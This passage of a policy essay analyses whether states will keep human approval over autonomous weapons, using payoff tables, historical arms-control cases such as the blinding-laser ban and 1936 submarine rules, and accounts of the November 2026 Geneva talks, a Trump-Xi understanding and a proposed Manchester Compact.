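Whatever B does, A does better by delegating. It gets 3 instead of 0 if B keeps human approval, and −2 instead of −5 if B delegates. B reasons the same way, so both delegate and end up with −2, although they could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The objection is right that restraint by one state alone is a mistake here, but both states would gain from an agreement that each could trust the other to keep, which is a reason to seek a treaty.

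The result changes if delegation is dangerous enough to the state that does it. Imagine that a patrol drone takes a warning shot for an attack and fires back. The other side's automatic defences answer within seconds, and both governments learn of the battle after a ship has sunk. Each machine may have worked exactly as its designers intended. If this risk costs both states 6 instead of 1 for each state that delegates, the table becomes:

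| | B keeps human approval | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps human approval | A 0, B 0 | A −10, B −2 |
| A delegates | A −2, B −10 | A −12, B −12 |

Now A does better by keeping human approval even if B delegates, and it needs neither a treaty nor any trust in B.

In both tables, a state delegates if the advantage outweighs the danger to itself, and it ignores the equal danger to its rival. If the accident risk lowered each state's payoff by 3, A would still gain 1 by delegating alone, while B would lose 7.

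Trust matters most in a third version of the game, where a state may lose more by falling behind than it gains by getting ahead, since it could lose the war. Suppose the state that falls behind loses 8 instead of 4, with the accident risk still at 6. If B keeps human approval, A prefers to keep it too (0 instead of −2). If B delegates, A gets −14 by keeping human approval and −12 by delegating, so it delegates. Each state wants to do whatever the other does, so a false report about the rival can start a race that neither wanted. In 1960 many American politicians, including John F. Kennedy, believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs soon showed that the United States was ahead.

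No single table fits every military decision. A ship's last-defense gun gives a large advantage and is unlikely to start a war, because it fires at a missile that is already attacking. A machine that could launch nuclear weapons would endanger the state that owns it at least as much as anyone else.

A state also gains less from delegating decisions to AI than from using AI as a whole. With Maven, US forces struck far more targets in Iran than they could have before, and the Pentagon says people still made the final decisions. A rival that dropped the final human approval would gain only the time that approval takes. The gain is much larger for a drone whose radio link an enemy has jammed. A legislature could keep much of that gain by letting the drone finish attacking a target that a person had already chosen but forbidding it to look for a new one.

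### Cheating that nobody can see

An agreement can move both states to 0 in the first table, but each could then gain 3 by cheating in secret. Suppose the numbers are yearly, each state looks ten years ahead, and a state that discovers cheating delegates as well from then on. Cheating that is discovered after one year gains 3 and then loses 2 in each of the next nine years, for a total of −15. Cheating that is discovered after six years gains 10 overall. Cheating breaks even at four years, so the agreement is worth keeping only if each side expects to catch the other sooner than that. If cheating could win a war in the first year, even quick discovery would come too late.

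Violations are slow to discover when the limits apply to software. A satellite can photograph missile silos, but a drone that waits for approval before it strikes may differ from one that does not only in a software setting. Inspectors who examined the software would not know if its owner changed it after they left. Few armed forces would allow the inspection, because the code could reveal which objects the sensors miss. If the system learned its rules from data, inspectors could not tell how it behaves by reading the code.

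Researchers have therefore looked for indirect checks. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep a sealed record of every attack, including what the operator saw, who approved it and when. The state would compute a short code, called a hash, from the record and send only the code to an international body, keeping the record itself secret. If someone later alleged a violation, the state would hand over the record and inspectors would compute the code again to see if it matched. Changing even one second of video would produce a different code, so a state could not alter its records afterwards without being detected. It could still stage an approval at the time or leave an attack unrecorded.

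Behaviour in battle also gives clues about whether drones choose their own targets. Drones that keep finding new moving targets after they lose radio contact are probably choosing for themselves, unless their operators control them through fibre-optic cables. If ten people control 500 drones that attack different targets in the same minute, nobody can have examined each target. But this evidence is available only once a war has begun. A treaty could instead limit things that inspectors can measure in peacetime, such as how long a drone can stay in the air or how large a warhead it carries. Those limits would also restrict drones that people control closely, and armies that rely on such drones would object.

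Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested in 2021 that states agree on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near one another, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for their navies in 1972. States would not need to verify who or what controls a vessel, because other crews could see whether it kept its distance. The agreement could prevent the kind of battle that starts with a warning shot. But if it made accidents rarer, it would also make delegation more attractive, as the game shows.

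### Blinding lasers and submarines

In October 1995, states adopted a protocol that bans laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. They acted before any army had used such weapons on a large scale. China, Russia and the United States all joined, and no army is known to have regularly used these weapons since. The protocol has no inspection system.

The ban on blinding lasers probably held because states gave up little by accepting it. Blinding an enemy soldier achieves little more than shooting him, and an army that introduced the weapon would expose its own soldiers to it. The ban was also narrowly defined, so armies kept their laser rangefinders and target markers, even though these can damage eyes by accident.

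Rules on submarine warfare, by contrast, did not hold. Under a protocol of 1936, a submarine could not normally sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, which in most conditions did not include the ship's own lifeboats. To obey, a submarine had to surface, losing the concealment that made it useful and exposing itself to any guns the merchant ship carried. Germany accepted the protocol in November 1936. On 3 September 1939, within hours of Britain's declaration of war, a German submarine sank the passenger liner Athenia without warning, killing more than 100 people. The submarine's commander later said he had taken the liner for an armed ship.

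Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio. This made it more dangerous for submarines to stop and inspect them, and Germany lifted its remaining restrictions step by step. The United States had accepted the same rules, but on 7 December 1941, hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, its navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal convicted Admiral Karl Dönitz of other crimes but did not base his sentence on breaches of the submarine rules, partly because of what the British and American navies had done.

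The protocol failed because keeping it took away most of a submarine's value, and a breach by one side gave the other a reason to break it too. Better inspection would not have saved it, because everybody could see that submarines were sinking ships without warning.

A rule that a person must approve every attack, even when the enemy jams the radio, has some of the same weakness. A ban on machines that select individual people as targets is closer to the laser ban, because it is narrower and would let armies use autonomy against missiles and tanks. Armies would still give up more than they did under the laser ban, since many of the people drones now kill are infantry. Adding a camera that recognises people to a drone is also much easier than building a blinding laser.

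### Geneva, November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They add a separate protocol to the convention for each kind of weapon, as they did for blinding lasers. The convention's 128 parties, including the United States, Russia and China, decide by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The Seventh Review Conference met from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide whether to begin negotiating a protocol on autonomous weapons.

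A group of government experts finished three years of preparation in September. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, the experts agreed that states should limit a weapon's targets, area, duration and scale of operation, and should be able to switch it off where feasible. They also agreed that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. They did not agree on what to prohibit. The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted to ban both autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour users cannot predict.

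The main proposals differed over whether the result should be binding and how soon it should be ready. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes the compromise offered by Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chosen to chair the CCW committee.

| Proposal | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
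| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted by the conference | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The United States argued that governments could revise a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia held that existing law covers autonomous weapons, Jurist reports.

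Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. Three weeks earlier, a committee of the UN General Assembly had called for negotiations by 163 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus opposed and China abstaining. During the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states, about three-quarters of the parties, that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but this was not enough under the consensus rule.

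Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept observers, including the European Union, out of the talks, which continued informally. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the draft through the last night. Løvold works with Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so the account is partisan, but it is the most detailed. On Friday afternoon the draft still provided for negotiations on a "framework protocol". That became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions. By about two in the morning it was an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with no mention of whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly rejected those words and the verb "negotiate". By half past three the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

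The supporters of a treaty gave way because they were afraid of leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico.

Under the conference's final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11, the experts are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without prejudging its nature. Their previous mandate, which UNODA (2025), the UN disarmament office, reproduces, was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The experts have thus moved from listing elements to writing the text, which the Swiss government called a "significant step forward". The instrument should set out how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and how states can put it into practice.

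Nearly everything else is undecided. The experts must consider whether the law needs developing and recommend whether states should adopt the text as a binding protocol. That recommendation also requires consensus, so one government could again block it in 2028. The experts next meet on 1 March 2027.

Løvold concludes that states that want rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. A majority could write a separate treaty, as states did for landmines in 1997, but it would bind only those that joined. 日本時事新聞 points out that rules without China, Russia and North Korea would bind Japan but not those neighbours. Such a treaty could still make the weapons disreputable and shrink the market for them. It would change rather little between rivals, because most signatories would be the states with the least to gain from delegating decisions to AI.

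### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

While the diplomats in Geneva argued over verbs, President Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, at a summit in Shenzhen. On 20 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told the broadcaster CNBC that the two had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes three descriptions of it. (Bessent says "SI", for superintelligence, where others say AI.)

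- Humans should be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These would be three different rules. The first would forbid the automatic guns that defend US warships. The second would permit them, unless shooting down a missile counts as a major action. The third would let a commander release 200 drones and leave them unsupervised, because a human launched the operation. Bessent did not define "major" or "involved", and an officer who only watches a screen is arguably involved.

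The Reuters report quotes no Chinese official, so it does not show that China would describe the understanding the same way. Eight days later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

The statement Xi and President Biden made in Lima in November 2024 was firmer in both respects. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the point in their published summaries of the meeting, and it concerns one decision that everybody can identify. It too is only a political statement, with no inspections, and it does not cover the computers that analyse a suspected attack.

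The game would lead us to expect this difference in clarity. Neither country wants a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake, so each gives up little by promising to prevent it. Conventional weapons offer larger advantages, and the two governments have so far used vague language about them. The Shenzhen understanding may still help if the danger is a race that starts from mistaken fear, since officers on each side could cite it when asking the other to explain a new system, though they would need a text to do so. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

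### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

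The plan applies to AI in general, so it could extend to power grids, which the Geneva talks do not cover. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, but not Israel, Iran or North Korea, and it also works by consensus. Britain can probably get agreement to a sentence about human control, because a government can sign one without changing anything it does. Disclosure of incidents would be harder to obtain but more useful. A state that had to report each time a system exceeded its role would give its rivals and its own parliament some evidence that it was keeping to its limits.

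If the EU diplomats' account is right, Britain resisted binding rules on weapons in Geneva shortly before it proposed worldwide principles of human control. The two positions are compatible only because such principles are not binding.

### Parliaments and publics

The game suggests a democratic argument for treaties. Voters in country A may want both countries to keep human approval, but A can secure that only through an agreement, not through its own laws. Most Americans in the Program for Public Consultation's poll wanted their country to seek a treaty. A government that never tries to negotiate one leaves those voters to choose between unilateral restraint and a race.

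Negotiation between governments is much less democratic. Delegates in Geneva settled the text in private, and the consensus rule let Russia, whose voters have no realistic way to remove their government, choose the verb for 127 other countries. A parliament usually sees such a text when it is finished and can only accept or reject it.

Binding treaties at least go before a legislature. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty. In Britain, ministers must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and the House of Commons can keep delaying ratification. Political statements go through neither procedure. Nobody voted on the Lima statement or the Shenzhen understanding, and nobody would have to vote on a Manchester Compact that took the same form. A president who restricts the armed forces through an informal promise at a summit can also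 lift the restriction just as easily and quietly.

International talks can also delay domestic law. A British parliamentary committee asked in September for a bill on AI, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first. If the G20 takes years to agree, or agrees on very little, Parliament will have waited for a text it did not write. Parliament could instead decide first which military and infrastructure decisions need a person, and ministers could then take that position to the G20. Denmark's parliament does something similar in EU affairs, where ministers must present their negotiating position to a committee before important decisions and may not proceed if a majority opposes it.

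A treaty also has to leave voters a way out. In June 2025 Finland's parliament voted by 157 to 18 to leave the landmine treaty, because Russia, which never joined it, had invaded Ukraine and shares a long border with Finland. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left too. Supporters of arms control regard this as a serious defeat, and it shows that competition can break a limit that had lasted for years. But the democratic procedure was rather good, because elected representatives debated the change in public, and the treaty required six months' notice and did not let a country leave in the middle of a war.

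Legislators who fear being left behind could write the same idea into domestic law. A statute might require human approval for attacks on people and let the legislature suspend that requirement, by a recorded vote, if a rival deployed weapons that attack people without such approval. Evidence about the rival would come mostly from the armed forces and intelligence agencies, which may want the limit gone, and the missile gap shows how wrong such evidence can be. A committee with security clearance and its own engineers should therefore examine the evidence before the vote. The suspension should end after a year unless the legislature renews it, so that a mistaken report does not remove the limit permanently.
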